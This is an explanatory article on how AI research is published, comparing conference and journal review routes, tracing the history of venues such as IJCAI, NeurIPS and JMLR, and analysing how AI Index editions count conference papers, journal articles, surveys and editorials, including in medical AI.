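# Conference papers and journal articles in AI research: how the mix has changed and how it shapes the work

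## How AI papers are published

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) report their work mainly in conference papers, journal articles and preprints. A conference paper has a length limit and a fixed submission deadline. Referees judge it once, within a few months, and if accepted it appears in the conference's proceedings. Authors can submit a journal article at any time and usually revise it in response to the referees before the editors accept it, with no meeting afterward. A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly before refereeing, or without any, usually on arXiv, a free online repository.

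In most sciences, researchers give talks at conferences and publish the finished record in journals. In computer science, a paper in the proceedings of a good conference counts as a publication, and much of AI follows that custom. The proportion of conference papers to journal articles depends on the decade, the subfield and the database used to count them. The mix may also affect the research itself, since people who work towards a deadline every few months could choose different problems from people who write for a journal.

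Some papers report no new results. A survey summarises existing research on a topic, which lets a newcomer learn the subject without reading several hundred papers. Databases usually label surveys "reviews", a word researchers also use for referees' reports. An editorial is a short comment in a journal, often by its editors, written to launch the journal, introduce an issue or discuss a question the field is debating. Some counts also classify commentaries, viewpoints and letters as editorials. A position paper argues for a view, for instance that researchers should stop relying on a certain benchmark.

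In the first issue of the journal *Machine Learning*, Langley's editorial, *On Machine Learning* (1986), explained why the field needed its own journal and pointed readers to Ross Quinlan's survey of work on decision trees in the same issue. Position papers appear in both journals and conferences. The Artificial Intelligence Journal accepts them, along with surveys, and its *Aims and scope* allows for "perhaps controversial" ones. ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, has a separate call for position papers.

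### The conference route

Suppose in the spring of 2026 a small university group finds a cheaper way to train a certain kind of neural network. The group aims for NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), one of the three big machine learning conferences along with ICML and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). The deadline for full papers is 6 May 2026, so the group writes up whatever it has by then.

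The NeurIPS (2026) handbook for authors and referees limits a paper's main text to nine pages. References, appendices and a file of code or data do not count toward the limit, and referees need not read supplementary material. Authors leave their names off. If a paper runs well over the limit or reveals who wrote it, the organisers can reject it before any referee sees it. Researchers call this a desk rejection.

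Referees then bid on the papers they would like to read, and the organisers use the bids to assign papers. Each paper also gets an area chair, a researcher who chases the referee reports, weighs them and recommends a decision. Authors received the reports on 22 July, eleven weeks after the deadline, and had five days to write a first reply. They then discussed the paper with the referees and area chair from 27 July to 3 August, after which the referees and area chair talked without them for another week. A reply can run to 10,000 characters per report and can include new results, but not a new version of the paper, because referees base their recommendations on the text submitted in May. Decisions came on 24 September, 141 days after the deadline.

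If NeurIPS accepts the paper, the group gets a tenth page and is expected to incorporate the referees' comments into the final version, which is not refereed again. Someone must then present the paper in person at the December meeting, which in 2026 takes place in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris. NeurIPS can withdraw the acceptance if nobody attends to present it.

If a conference rejects a paper, the group that wrote it waits for the next deadline. ICML has tentatively set its 2027 paper deadline for 22 January, with decisions on 3 May and the conference starting on 31 July. Review there starts from scratch, with referees who may never have seen the earlier reports. NeurIPS tells its referees not to look for reports from an earlier submission. A sensible group will fix the problems the first referees found, but it is not required to.

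### The journal route

The group could instead send the same paper to a journal on the same day, 6 May 2026. With no deadline to meet, it could also wait until August and run the missing experiment first.

The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR), a free online journal, is an example of how the first stage works. Researchers founded it in 2000 (Pedregosa, Maharaj and colleagues, *Retrospectives from 20 Years of JMLR*, 2022). An editor-in-chief scans each paper and can reject it immediately. Otherwise it goes to an action editor, whose job is roughly that of an area chair and who can reject it with a single short report. If neither editor rejects it, three referees write detailed reports. Papers of up to 35 pages, including appendices, are acceptable. Longer ones take longer, and authors have to justify a length above 50 pages. JMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the average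 time to a decision as around three months.

A journal's first decision is rarely to accept a paper. At most journals the usual favorable decision is a "major revision", in which the authors run more experiments, rewrite the paper, and answer the reports point by point. The editor normally sends the new version back to the same referees. JMLR formally only accepts or rejects papers, but an action editor can reject a paper and invite the authors to resubmit it, which has much the same effect. The editors of a Springer data-mining journal say in their *Submission guidelines* that they very rarely accept a paper on first submission, and that accepted papers often go through two or three rounds.

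For the Artificial Intelligence Journal, a mirrored copy of the publisher's page lists 172 days from submission to a decision after refereeing, and 389 days from submission to acceptance. It also lists six days to a "first decision", presumably because many submissions are desk-rejected. On that schedule, the group would get its reports in late October 2026 and its acceptance at the end of May 2027, about half a year after the conference version became public. Even if NeurIPS rejected the paper and ICML then accepted it, the ICML acceptance would come about four weeks before the journal's.

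Two rounds of review don't have to be slow, however. The call for papers for a 2023 special issue of *Machine Learning* set dates for both rounds. Papers were due on 5 March, first decisions on 28 April, revised versions on 13 June and final decisions on 28 July. The whole process was scheduled to take 145 days, four more than NeurIPS needed for one round in 2026. Much of the difference in speed between journals and conferences seems to come from journals' lack of fixed dates rather than from the second round.

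### Where preprints come in, and how one result becomes three papers

Researchers can post a preprint at almost any point in conference or journal publication, including before submission, on the day they submit, or after a rejection. JMLR and NeurIPS both accept work that is already available as a preprint. Because NeurIPS refereeing is anonymous and a preprint carries the authors' names, the conference tells referees not to search for preprints, and authors not to write "Under review at NeurIPS" on them or advertise them aggressively. ICML has a similar rule. A preprint also records when the work appeared. For the 2026 conference, NeurIPS generally treated anything that appeared online after 1 March as contemporaneous, whether it was on arXiv or formally published, meaning that referees shouldn't reject a submission by comparison with it.

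NeurIPS and JMLR both forbid authors from submitting a paper to a conference and a journal at the same time. Authors can publish in one and then the other, so the same result can appear as a preprint in May 2026, a conference paper in December, and a journal article a year or more later. The article has to add something. JMLR's editors may accept new theoretical results, an entirely new application or significant new analysis, but they don't count proofs left out of the conference version, small variations on the old experiments, or extra background. Other editors set a minimum percentage. Those of a special issue of *Machine Learning* asked for at least 30% new material, and the guest editors of Discovery Science 2025's *Special Issue on Machine Learning Journal* kept that figure for papers due in February 2026. A database that covers preprints, conference papers and journal articles will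 then list mostly the same work three times, with three dates.

Papers occasionally go from a journal to a conference. NeurIPS (2026) invited 88 journal papers to its meeting as posters, 64 of them from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a younger sister journal of JMLR. One of them, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, appeared on arXiv in October 2023 and reaches the conference three years later, after journal publication. The three big conferences also have a joint scheme for presenting journal papers. According to NeurIPS's answers to authors, the scheme excludes articles that extend their authors' own conference papers, so authors can't use it to present the same result at conferences twice.

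### How the venues began

Reddy (2005), who came to Stanford as a graduate student in 1963, remembered several active AI groups with no organised way to share ideas (*The Origins of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI)*). The first International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) changed that. It ran from 7 to 9 May 1969 in Washington (IJCAI, *Proceedings of the First International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, 1969). About 600 people came to hear 63 papers, and all of them could take home the proceedings (Nilsson, *Conferences, Books, and Funding*, 2009). IJCAI met every second year until 2015 and has met yearly since 2016.

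The Artificial Intelligence Journal followed in 1970 and stayed small for a long time. It grew from 300 pages in its first year to almost 2,400 in 1991, and published almost six hundred papers over the whole period (Bobrow, 1993, *Artificial intelligence in perspective*). That is fewer than thirty papers a year, less than half the number presented over three days at the first IJCAI.

Reddy helped run the IJCAI meetings of 1977 and 1979, which convinced him that the field needed a permanent society with paid staff. This led to the founding of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Its first conference took place at Stanford on 19 to 21 August 1980, as AAAI (1980) had announced that April.

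Machine learning split off in the same years. Its researchers had met at summer workshops since 1980, and these grew into ICML, which was first called a conference in 1993. ICML appears to include the workshops in its numbering, since it called its 2026 meeting the forty-third. Langley and his fellow editors started the journal *Machine Learning* in 1986 because existing journals published few papers on learning relative to the activity in the field. NeurIPS began in 1987 with 90 papers, according to Paper Copilot, a website that collects conference statistics. It accepted around 150 papers a year through the 1990s and more than 5,000 in 2025.

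ICLR, the youngest of the three big conferences, first met in 2013. The physicist Paul Ginsparg started arXiv in 1991 at Los Alamos National Laboratory so that physicists could read each other's papers before journals printed them. arXiv added a computer science section in 1998.

### Why computing relies on conferences

The usual explanation for computing's reliance on conferences has two parts. Franceschet (2010), in *The role of conference publications in computer science*, writes that conferences publish quickly and regularly and bring people together to discuss the work, both of which matter more in a young, fast-changing discipline. Freyne and colleagues (2010), in *Relative Status of Journal and Conference Publications in Computer Science*, add that conferences often take less than half as long as journals to publish a submission. They also note that a conference paper in other fields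 is usually an extended abstract that gets only light refereeing, while in computing it is a full paper that three to five referees have read, so researchers saw little need to publish it again.

The history supports the argument about meetings, at least for the early decades. Reddy says IJCAI was the only way AI researchers had to get together in the 1970s, and anyone who stayed home in 1969 missed both the talks and the handing out of the proceedings. That reason is much weaker now, because anyone with an internet connection can read a preprint months before the meeting. The argument that the field is young also gets weaker every year, as IJCAI is now 57 years old. The argument about speed has held up best, although preprints are even faster. Today a conference mostly adds the referees' verdict, on a known date, and the chance to talk to the authors.

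### What each route might favour

Critics warned about this system well before the conferences reached their present size. Franceschet collected their complaints that referees have little time, that authors have few pages and hardly any chance to polish a paper after the reports arrive, and that the best researchers are overloaded with refereeing. Authors then submit at the deadline whether or not the work is ready, and divide it into pieces that fit inside a year. Dan Reed, who then chaired the board of the Computing Research Association, called the pieces "publishing quarks". Lance Fortnow expected an emphasis on safe, incremental papers. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider thought unusual papers would suffer most, because they take longest to read and an overloaded referee will misjudge them. ICML's organisers (2026) have a related worry about "thinly sliced contributions", large batches of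 papers that vary one theme, but they say generative AI tools have made this worse, so annual deadlines may not be the only cause.

Deadlines also help people finish work. A group that hears within five months that its idea is weak can drop it, and a nine-page paper suits a single clear finding that others can check before the next meeting. Organisers can also counter the bias. In 2026 NeurIPS let authors mark a paper as a high-risk idea with preliminary results, or as a negative result, but warned that it expected the bar for both to be high.

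Journals should suit long proofs, large comparisons and surveys, as well as papers with mistakes that a second round of review would catch. They may suit work that dates quickly less well, because a method that has to beat the best existing one may face a new competitor at each round of a year-long revision. Waiting is also hard on doctoral students who need a publication before looking for a job. Referees who can demand changes can also make an unusual paper more conventional, so it isn't clear that slower publication leads to bolder research.

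Any difference between conference papers and journal articles could have several causes. Deadlines might change which projects people start. Or people might do the same projects regardless and send the quick ones to conferences and the long ones to journals, in which case the venue sorts the research without shaping it. Referees might also select different kinds of work. Counts of published papers aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. A rule change at a single venue provides better evidence, because the authors and subject stay roughly the same.

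## Counting paper types: the AI Index from 2000 to 2024

The AI Index, an annual statistical report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), is a common source for how much AI research appears at conferences and how much in journals. Its editions from 2021 to 2026 cover papers from 2000 to 2024. Its team has changed databases several times, and each database sorts papers differently. Between the 2022 and 2026 editions, the number of journal articles per AI conference paper ranges from 1.2 to 5.7, although the years these ratios describe are at most three apart.

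### From 2000 to 2020

The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) took its counts by paper type from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of publication records that Microsoft's software collected from the web. In these data, AI conference papers grew fourfold between 2000 and 2019, while journal articles grew 5.4-fold between 2000 and 2020. The difference comes from the extra year, because journal articles rose 34.5% in 2020. Between 2000 and 2019, they also grew about fourfold.

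The two types grew at different times, however. The number of conference papers was only 9% higher in 2019 than in 2010, so nearly all of their growth came in the first decade. The next edition used data from a different supplier, in which the number of AI journal articles rose only slightly from 2010 to 2015 and then grew almost 2.5 times by 2021. One likely reason for the later growth is that researchers in medicine, engineering and other journal-based fields took up machine learning after 2015, though these counts aren't enough to test this.

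The counts also depend on how AI is defined. Microsoft's database had separate labels for artificial intelligence and machine learning, and the main counts used only the first. As a result, they included only a quarter of the papers from the 2020 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The AI Index appendix repeats the counts with a wider definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which covers both labels and their subtopics. For example, a biology paper with the machine learning label but not the AI label counts only under the OECD definition.

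Under the narrow definition, AI made up 2.2% of the world's journal articles and 20.2% of its conference papers in 2020. Under the wide one, the shares were 7.9% and 37.6%. Both counts use the same database and year, but the wide definition includes 3.6 times as many journal articles and only 1.9 times as many conference papers, which nearly doubles the ratio of journal articles to conference papers. The measured mix therefore depends largely on whether the count includes people who use AI in other subjects.

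Growth rates depend just as much on the data source. For the same edition, the publisher Elsevier searched its own database, Scopus, using about 800 search terms and a classifier trained on some 1,500 publications. It found that the number of refereed AI publications of all kinds grew nearly twelvefold from 2000 to 2019, about three times the growth in Microsoft's data.

None of these series goes back before 2000. Elsevier's staff told the Index team that Scopus records are most reliable for papers published after 1995, and the raw data start in 1996. For earlier decades, the best figures come from individual venues, such as the first IJCAI meetings and the Artificial Intelligence Journal, but they can't be used to work out the share of each paper type.

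### Three counts of 2021

For the 2022 edition, the Index team used data from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. CSET merged six sources, including Web of Science, Microsoft's database, arXiv and a large Chinese database, and used a classifier to pick out English-language papers on AI. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) lists 334,497 AI publications for 2021, of which 51.5% were journal articles, 21.5% were conference papers, and 17.0% were papers in repositories such as arXiv. The rest were books, book chapters, theses and items of unknown type.

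A year later CSET added Chinese-language papers, which it found with Chinese keywords. In Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), the total for 2021 rose to 496,010, and the mix became 60% journals, 17% conferences and 13% repositories. The new total included about 121,000 more journal articles but only 13,000 more conference papers. Some of the additions may be English-language records that reached the databases late, but most presumably come from Chinese journals. The number of theses rose from 1,140 to 29,880, which also suggests that the Chinese sources were the main cause of the increase.

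The next revision was larger. According to the AI Index's methods notes, CSET changed its list of sources, adding the open catalogues OpenAlex and the Lens. It also changed how it classified papers. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) counts 31,629 AI conference papers for 2021, where the two previous editions had 71,920 and 85,094. Its count of journal articles for 2021 is about 222,700, calculated from the 2022 figure and its growth rate. The number of journal articles per conference paper for 2021 rises from 2.4 to 3.4 to 7.0 over the three editions.

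Even the direction of the trend depends on the edition. In the 2022 and 2023 editions, the number of AI conference papers peaked in 2019 and had fallen by about a fifth by 2021. In the 2024 edition, it rose from 22,727 in 2020 to 31,629 in 2021 and 41,174 in 2022.

Part of the explanation may be that CSET now let one paper have several labels. The types listed for 2022 add up to about 295,500, but the edition's total is only 242,290 publications. About 96% of these are labelled "journal". Only 5,070 are labelled "preprint", whereas the previous edition listed 65,210 repository papers for 2021. CSET may have merged most preprints with their published versions or left many of them out, but the published counts don't show which.

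### Did conferences lose ground in 2024?

Since 2025 the Index team has counted papers itself using OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly records, and running a classifier over those filed under computer science. This leaves out much AI work in other subjects, where journals are the usual outlet, and the share of conference papers is higher than in earlier counts, as one would expect. In Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), journals accounted for 41.8% of AI publications in 2023 and conferences for 34.3%. Ten years earlier the shares were 52.6% and 36.4%.

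Both shares fell because preprints grew faster than either type. Among journal articles and conference papers alone, the conference share rose from 41% in 2013 to 45% in 2023, as conference papers grew from roughly 37,000 to 83,000 and journal articles from about 54,000 to 101,000. It is hard to be sure of these figures because the chapter repeats the previous chart, on AI's share of all computer science papers, where the chart by venue should be. The repeated chart ends at 41.76%, and the text gives 41.8% for journals. The journal figure may have come from the wrong chart, or the match may be a coincidence.

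Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) extends the series to 2024 and reports shares of 62.8% for journals and 23.8% for conferences. The conference share appears to have fallen by more than ten percentage points in a year, after falling by about two over the previous ten years.

This time the chart is available, so the stated shares can be checked against it. It shows, in thousands, 124.0 journal articles, 62.5 repository papers, 62.0 conference papers, 13.0 books and 2.3 other items. Journals therefore make up about 47% of the total and conferences about 23.5%. Without the repository papers, the shares are about 62% and 31%. The stated journal share therefore seems to exclude preprints, while the stated conference share seems to include them. The two percentages can't have the same denominator, because the chart has two journal articles for every conference paper and the stated shares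 imply 2.6.

(There is another small oddity. The sum of the types is exactly 6,000 more than the edition's total of 257,890 publications. That may be overlap between types, but such a round difference could also be a typing error in one of the numbers. It changes the shares by about a point at most.)

The table puts the five most recent editions side by side. The counts for 2023 are calculated from the stated shares.

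| Edition | Database | Year counted | Journal articles | Conference papers | Journal articles per conference paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, 2022 | CSET, English only | 2021 | 172,000 | 72,000 | 2.4 |
| Stanford HAI, 2023 | CSET, English and Chinese | 2021 | 293,000 | 85,000 | 3.4 |
| Stanford HAI, 2024 | CSET, new sources | 2022 | 233,000 | 41,000 | 5.7 |
| Stanford HAI, 2025 | OpenAlex, computer science | 2023 | 101,000 | 83,000 | 1.2 |
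| Stanford HAI, 2026 | OpenAlex, computer science | 2024 | 124,000 | 62,000 | 2.0 |

Even with the correct denominator, the conference share falls from 34.3% to about 23.5%, and the number of conference papers falls by about 21,000, or a quarter. Total attendance at the 16 large conferences the Index follows went up that year. A real drop this large seems very unlikely, and the data could have produced an apparent one in several ways.

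The 2026 edition itself points to late labelling. A catalogue may keep listing a conference paper as a repository paper until someone adds the proceedings record. This has happened in Microsoft's database, where many conference papers were listed under arXiv, and delays at other bibliographies left some 2020 papers without their conference.

Late labels alone can't explain the drop, though, unless the delay became much worse between editions. The 2025 edition's last year, 2023, was about as recent when the team counted it as 2024 was in the following edition, so the same delay should have lowered both figures. Keeping conferences at 34.3% in 2024 would mean relabelling about 26,000 of the 62,500 repository papers as conference papers, or more than four in ten.

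A change in the catalogue's records is a more likely explanation. The share of AI publications with no known country rose from 20.7% for 2023 to 39.3% for 2024, which Stanford HAI attributes to changes in metadata coverage. Between the same two years, universities' share of publications fell from 84.9% to 68.1%, and government institutions' share rose from 4.9% to 12.4%. The mix of institutions publishing AI research doesn't change that fast, so the records or the way the team processed them must have changed. If OpenAlex lost the affiliations of tens of thousands of papers, it could easily have lost the names of their conferences too.

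Between the two editions, the team also changed how it calculates shares. Machine learning was the topic of 75.7% of AI publications in the 2025 edition, while the 2026 edition gives it 37% of all topic labels, and one paper can have several labels. The percentage fell even though the number of machine learning papers rose.

Every share also depends on whether a catalogue merges the preprint, conference and journal records of one work or lists them separately. If it merges them and counts the work as a preprint, conference papers are undercounted most, because machine learning authors post so many preprints. Between the two editions, OpenAlex's count of everything outside journals and conferences rose by about 20,000, nearly the same as the drop in conference papers. Conference papers may have been reclassified, but ordinary growth in preprints would look much the same.

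Conferences' share of AI publications in computer science appears to have fallen by a couple of percentage points in the ten years to 2023, as preprints grew. The 2024 figure is not yet enough to establish a break in that trend. A later edition that uses the same catalogue and revises the 2024 figure would help to settle the question.

### Surveys and editorials

None of the six editions lists surveys or editorials separately. The Index team sorts papers by where they appeared, so a survey in a journal is counted with articles that report new results. Finding surveys requires a database that labels each document by its content, such as Clarivate's Web of Science.

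A Web of Science search on AI returned 117,974 documents, of which 71.2% were articles, 23.1% proceedings papers and 2.5% reviews (surveys). If each document has one label, the remaining 3.2% were editorials, letters, book reviews and other types.

Surveys are far more prominent among highly cited papers. Ho and Prieto-Gutierrez (2024), in *A Bibliometric Analysis of Highly Cited Artificial Intelligence Publications*, found 3,044 documents from 1991 to 2022 in Web of Science's main science index that had at least 100 citations by the end of 2022. Of these, 79% were articles, 20% reviews, 5.1% proceedings papers and 1.1% editorials. The reviews averaged 274 citations and the articles 229.

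These percentages add up to more than 100 because Web of Science can give a document two types. All 156 proceedings papers in the set were also classed as articles, presumably because a journal published them, for instance in a special issue. The index covers journals, and Clarivate keeps a separate one for conference proceedings. Most conference papers were therefore not eligible, so the 5.1% doesn't measure how often people cite them. Comparing the 20% with the 2.5% also overstates the difference, because the larger set includes proceedings. Among articles and reviews alone, reviews made up about 3% of the larger set and 20% of the highly cited one, still roughly a sixfold difference.

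A worse problem is that the set evidently includes many articles that aren't about artificial intelligence. Ho and Prieto-Gutierrez searched for the abbreviation "AI" as well as the full phrase, and tried to discard other meanings, including artificial insemination. But two of the ten journals with the most highly cited articles are *Theriogenology*, on animal reproduction, and the *Journal of Dairy Science*. The author with the most highly cited articles is B. L. Bassler, a bacteriologist known for work on signalling molecules called autoinducers, which biologists also shorten to AI. The two animal journals account for only 68 of the 2,394 articles, too few to change the shares much on their own. But nobody knows how many other unrelated articles are in the set, so the 20% is a rough figure at best.

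Surveys may still collect citations out of proportion to their number, since a newcomer can cite one survey in place of thirty papers. That would give journals and authors a reason to produce them. Neither count shows whether the share of surveys has grown over the decades. Measuring that would require applying the same search and labels to each year. Both counts also average across subjects, and medicine has many more surveys and editorials than the average.

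### Countries and paper types

Authors in different countries also divide their work differently between conferences and journals. According to the 2021 edition of the AI Index, papers by authors in the United States received 40.1% of all citations to AI conference papers in 2020, while China's received 11.8% and the European Union's 10.9%. For journal articles, China was slightly ahead, with 20.7% to the United States' 19.8%. The pattern also holds under the OECD's definition of AI, which is wider than the Index's. Under that definition, the United States had 3.4 times China's share of conference citations, and China's lead in journal citations was still tiny.

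The gap narrowed in later editions, but part of the change comes from the counting. For 2021, Stanford HAI gave the United States 29.5% of conference citations and China 15.3% when it counted only English-language papers. When it added Chinese-language papers in the 2023 edition, the shares for the same year were 23.9% and 22.0%. China led in journal citations by 27.8% to 17.5% in the English-only count and by 29.1% to 15.1% with Chinese-language papers included. Microsoft's database also split the credit for a paper between its authors' countries, while the Index's later counts with OpenAlex give each country full credit, so shares from different editions aren't strictly comparable. Stanford HAI did report in the 2023 edition that the gap in conference citations was closing within that edition's own series, which is better evidence than a comparison between editions.

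The figures in the same editions imply that in 2021, counting only English-language papers, authors in China published about 2.7 journal articles for every conference paper and authors in the United States about 1.9. With Chinese-language papers included, China's ratio rises to 5.2 and the American ratio to 2.0. Much of the difference between the two countries therefore comes from papers in Chinese, which Chinese researchers can publish in a large set of journals.

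The 2023 edition was the last to split citations by both country and paper type, and newer figures combine all types. In 2024 China had 20.6% of citations to AI publications in computer science, Europe 19.5% and the United States 12.6%, according to the 2026 edition. In 2023 the shares were 22.6%, 20.9% and 13.0%. China's share of publications appeared to fall from 23.2% to 17.8%, but the share with no known country nearly doubled in the same year, so the fall probably isn't real.

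Missing records have less effect on the list of each year's 100 most-cited AI publications, because famous papers usually have complete records. Authors in the United States contributed to 64 of the papers from 2021 and 46 of those from 2024, while authors in China contributed to 33 and 41. A paper with authors in both countries counts for both. This suggests that the American lead in 2020 conference citations was out of date a few years later, although nobody has repeated that exact count.

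### Company technical reports

Some of the most influential AI documents are neither conference papers nor journal articles. Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index lists the technical reports on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 language models among the most highly cited AI publications of 2023. Both companies posted their reports on arXiv without first having them refereed by a conference or journal. A catalogue will label such a report a repository paper, the same label it gives a student's preprint that may later appear at NeurIPS.

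Companies build most of the leading AI models. In 2025, companies alone produced 87 of the 95 models that the research group Epoch AI listed as notable. Someone who wants to know how those models work will usually have to start with a company's own report, which counts of journal articles and conference papers leave out.

The reports have also become less informative. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the number of parameters, training data size or training time for several of their largest models. A journal referee could ask for the missing numbers, and the editor could refuse the paper without them, but a company can post its own report without this review.

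Over the same period, companies' share of the top 100 publications shrank. Companies working without university partners had 17 of the papers from 2021, 19 from 2022, 7 from 2023 and 6 from 2024. According to the 2025 edition, this is because many company laboratories publish less often or disclose less when they do. The 2024 figure may still change as citations accumulate, but the drop came in 2023 and still appears in the newer edition. The few company reports that remain can still be cited more than almost any other publication.

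### All conferences and the few most selective ones

The counts cover every meeting that publishes proceedings, not just the ones AI researchers usually mean by "the conferences", which are NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and perhaps a dozen others. Microsoft's team picked 20 top conferences in its data and found that they published 13.7% of all AI conference papers and received 47% of the citations. The appendix to the 2021 edition gives the number of papers involved as 103,000 and dates it to 2020, but that is far more than all the AI conference papers the edition counted for that year, so it must cover many years.

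Based on those shares, papers at the 20 conferences received on average more than five times as many citations as papers at other conferences. This is partly because the team used citation counts, along with prestige and number of papers, to choose the 20. About six of every seven AI conference papers appeared at other conferences, so changes in the total mostly reflect those meetings.

Leading conferences also differ from AI publications as a whole in who writes the papers. A study by Ahmed and Wahed, reproduced in the 2021 edition, found that 29.0% of the papers at NeurIPS in 2019 had authors from large technology companies on the Fortune Global 500 list. The figure for IJCAI, the lowest of the ten conferences studied, was 17.5%. Companies accounted for 5.2% of AI publications of every kind in 2021. The two studies define a company differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide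 gap. Using the all-conference figures to describe work at NeurIPS would misrepresent who writes it, and might well misrepresent its topics and methods too.

The selective conferences may therefore have grown from 2010 to 2019 even though the total number of conference papers stayed flat. NeurIPS has grown a great deal since the 1990s, but the papers it accepted in 2025 equal only about 8% of the 62,000 conference papers counted for 2024. If NeurIPS doubled in size, the total would rise by about 8%, less than half the difference between the 2022 and 2023 editions' counts of conference papers for 2021.

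## AI in medicine: a literature of journals, surveys and editorials

In medicine, as in most sciences, journal articles count most, and researchers who apply AI to medicine mostly follow that custom. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Software as a Medical Device (AI-SaMD)*, a systematic review, covers 62 studies, 57 published in journals and three at conferences. The review attributes this to the research needing more validation than most, and more room to describe it.

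### Growth, and what the counts leave out

Klingelhöfer, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Research on artificial intelligence, machine and deep learning in medicine*, found 29,192 original articles on medical AI in Web of Science, with the annual number rising from 435 in 2017 to 9,218 in 2022. Tran, Vu and colleagues (2019), in *Global Evolution of Research in Artificial Intelligence in Health and Medicine*, had found nearly as many papers, 27,451, from before 2019 in the same database. Tran and colleagues included robotics in their search terms, and robot-assisted surgery was their largest topic. Klingelhöfer and colleagues searched titles for artificial intelligence, machine learning and deep learning.

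Later counts show the same growth and also vary with the search. Stanford HAI counted 1,311 medical AI papers from 2021 and 5,477 from 2025 in PubMed Central, a free archive of full texts. Its 2023 count was 1,900, while *Peer Review of “Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare”* gives 23,306 for that year from PubMed, the much larger index of medical literature. In *ChatGPT-related research in medical education*, Liu and Huang (2026) found 665 papers in Web of Science and 1,106 in PubMed on the same day.

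Most of these counts, including the one by Tran and colleagues, leave out conference papers. *A bibliometric analysis of the advance of artificial intelligence in medicine* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) kept only what Web of Science labels an "article", which removes surveys and editorials too. *Global Trends of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Family Medicine* (Baran and İlhan, 2026) started with 4,636 Scopus records and removed 1,184, about a quarter, by keeping only articles and surveys. The number of papers left after screening rose from 531 in 2024 to 792 in 2025.

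Reviews of AI in medicine sometimes exclude conference papers because of a misunderstanding between fields. *Mapping the generative era* (Peng, Tuo and colleagues, 2026) counted papers on language models in health care and found 4 from 2022, 198 from 2023, 696 from 2024 and 1,327 from 2025. It left out conference papers, along with editorials, letters and preprints, as sources without peer review. That description fits an abstract from a cardiology meeting, but NeurIPS papers are peer reviewed.

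Counts limited to journals probably underrepresent the technical side of medical AI most. Many researchers who build systems for reading scans publish at MICCAI, a yearly conference on medical image computing, and these counts miss that work unless someone later extends it into a journal article. Conference papers are still a minority in counts that include them. *Machine Learning in Primary Health Care* lists 838 journal articles and 165 conference papers from Scopus, and *Bibliometric Mapping of 40 Years of AI in Nursing* lists 346 and 85 from Web of Science. That is four or five journal articles for every conference paper, compared with two in Stanford HAI's 2024 count for AI within computer science.

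### The ethics of teaching with AI

When a subject is small, researchers can read and sort every paper themselves instead of relying on database labels. Itani, Gronseth and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical considerations for teaching with artificial intelligence*, did this for the ethics of using AI in medical education. They searched PubMed, Embase and Web of Science for refereed papers in English from 2018 to October 2023, excluding conference proceedings, book chapters and reports. The search returned 193 records, 76 of them duplicates. Two people screened each of the other 117, and the team dropped 35, which left 82 papers from 50 journals.

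Thirty of the 82 papers (37%) were surveys, 24 (29%) were empirical, 23 (28%) were editorials (including letters, viewpoints and commentaries) and five (6%) were theoretical. Surveys outnumbered the studies that reported data, though many of the surveys presumably drew on work from outside this narrow topic.

The journals' section headings did not reliably show what a paper contained. Some surveys appeared under "Original Research", and some theoretical papers appeared under "Research Paper". Sorting the 82 papers by heading would therefore have overstated the amount of new research.

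The type of paper also depended on the question. Of the 30 papers on bringing AI into medical teaching, 15 were surveys, nine were editorials and six were empirical. Five of the six papers on the challenges of bringing it in were editorials, but five of the seven on whether students are ready to use medical AI were empirical, since a researcher can answer that with a questionnaire. The mix also changed over time. The only two papers from 2018 were editorials, surveys began in 2019, and empirical papers came in the second half of the period.

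A larger review of the same kind, *Responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare*, found a similar mix. Of its 673 papers on ethical principles in medical AI, 44% were surveys, 25% original research and 18% opinion pieces. However, both reviews are about ethics, a subject that invites argument. Surveys and editorials each made up only 8% of the nursing count, so these two reviews are weak evidence about medical AI as a whole.

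### The first papers on ChatGPT

Medical journals began publishing papers on ChatGPT soon after OpenAI released it in November 2022, when hardly anyone had studied it. In *A SWOT (Strengths, Weaknesses, Opportunities, and Threats) Analysis of ChatGPT*, Gödde, Nöhl and colleagues (2023) examined 160 papers on ChatGPT that PubMed listed from December 2022 to March 2023. They classed 77 (48%) as editorials or letters, 43 (27%) as essays or commentaries and 21 (13%) as studies. For the 53 papers with usable dates, publication took 16 days on average.

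Barrington, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *A Bibliometric Analysis of the Rise of ChatGPT in Medical Research*, searched four databases and included 267 papers, all from the first half of 2023. They counted 91 letters (35.2%), 81 commentaries or editorials (31.3%) and 78 research articles (30.2%). The percentages fit a total of about 259, so a few papers may have gone unclassified. With either total, letters, commentaries and editorials made up about two-thirds of the papers.

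Barrington and colleagues attribute this to doctors' urgent need to discuss the technology, and to commentary being quicker to write than a controlled study is to run. Later figures fit this explanation. Peng and colleagues counted 1,327 papers for 2025, none of them commentary, so a good deal of research did follow.

| Subject and source | Papers | Articles or studies | Surveys | Comment | Conference papers |
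|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care (*Machine Learning in Primary Health Care*) | 1,152 | 73% | 6% | 1% | 14% |
| Nursing (*Bibliometric Mapping of 40 Years of AI in Nursing*) | 530 | 65% | 8% | 8% | 16% |
| Ethics of teaching with AI (Itani and colleagues) | 82 | 29% | 37% | 28% | left out |
| Ethics of medical AI (*Responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare*) | 673 | 25% | 44% | 18% | not listed |
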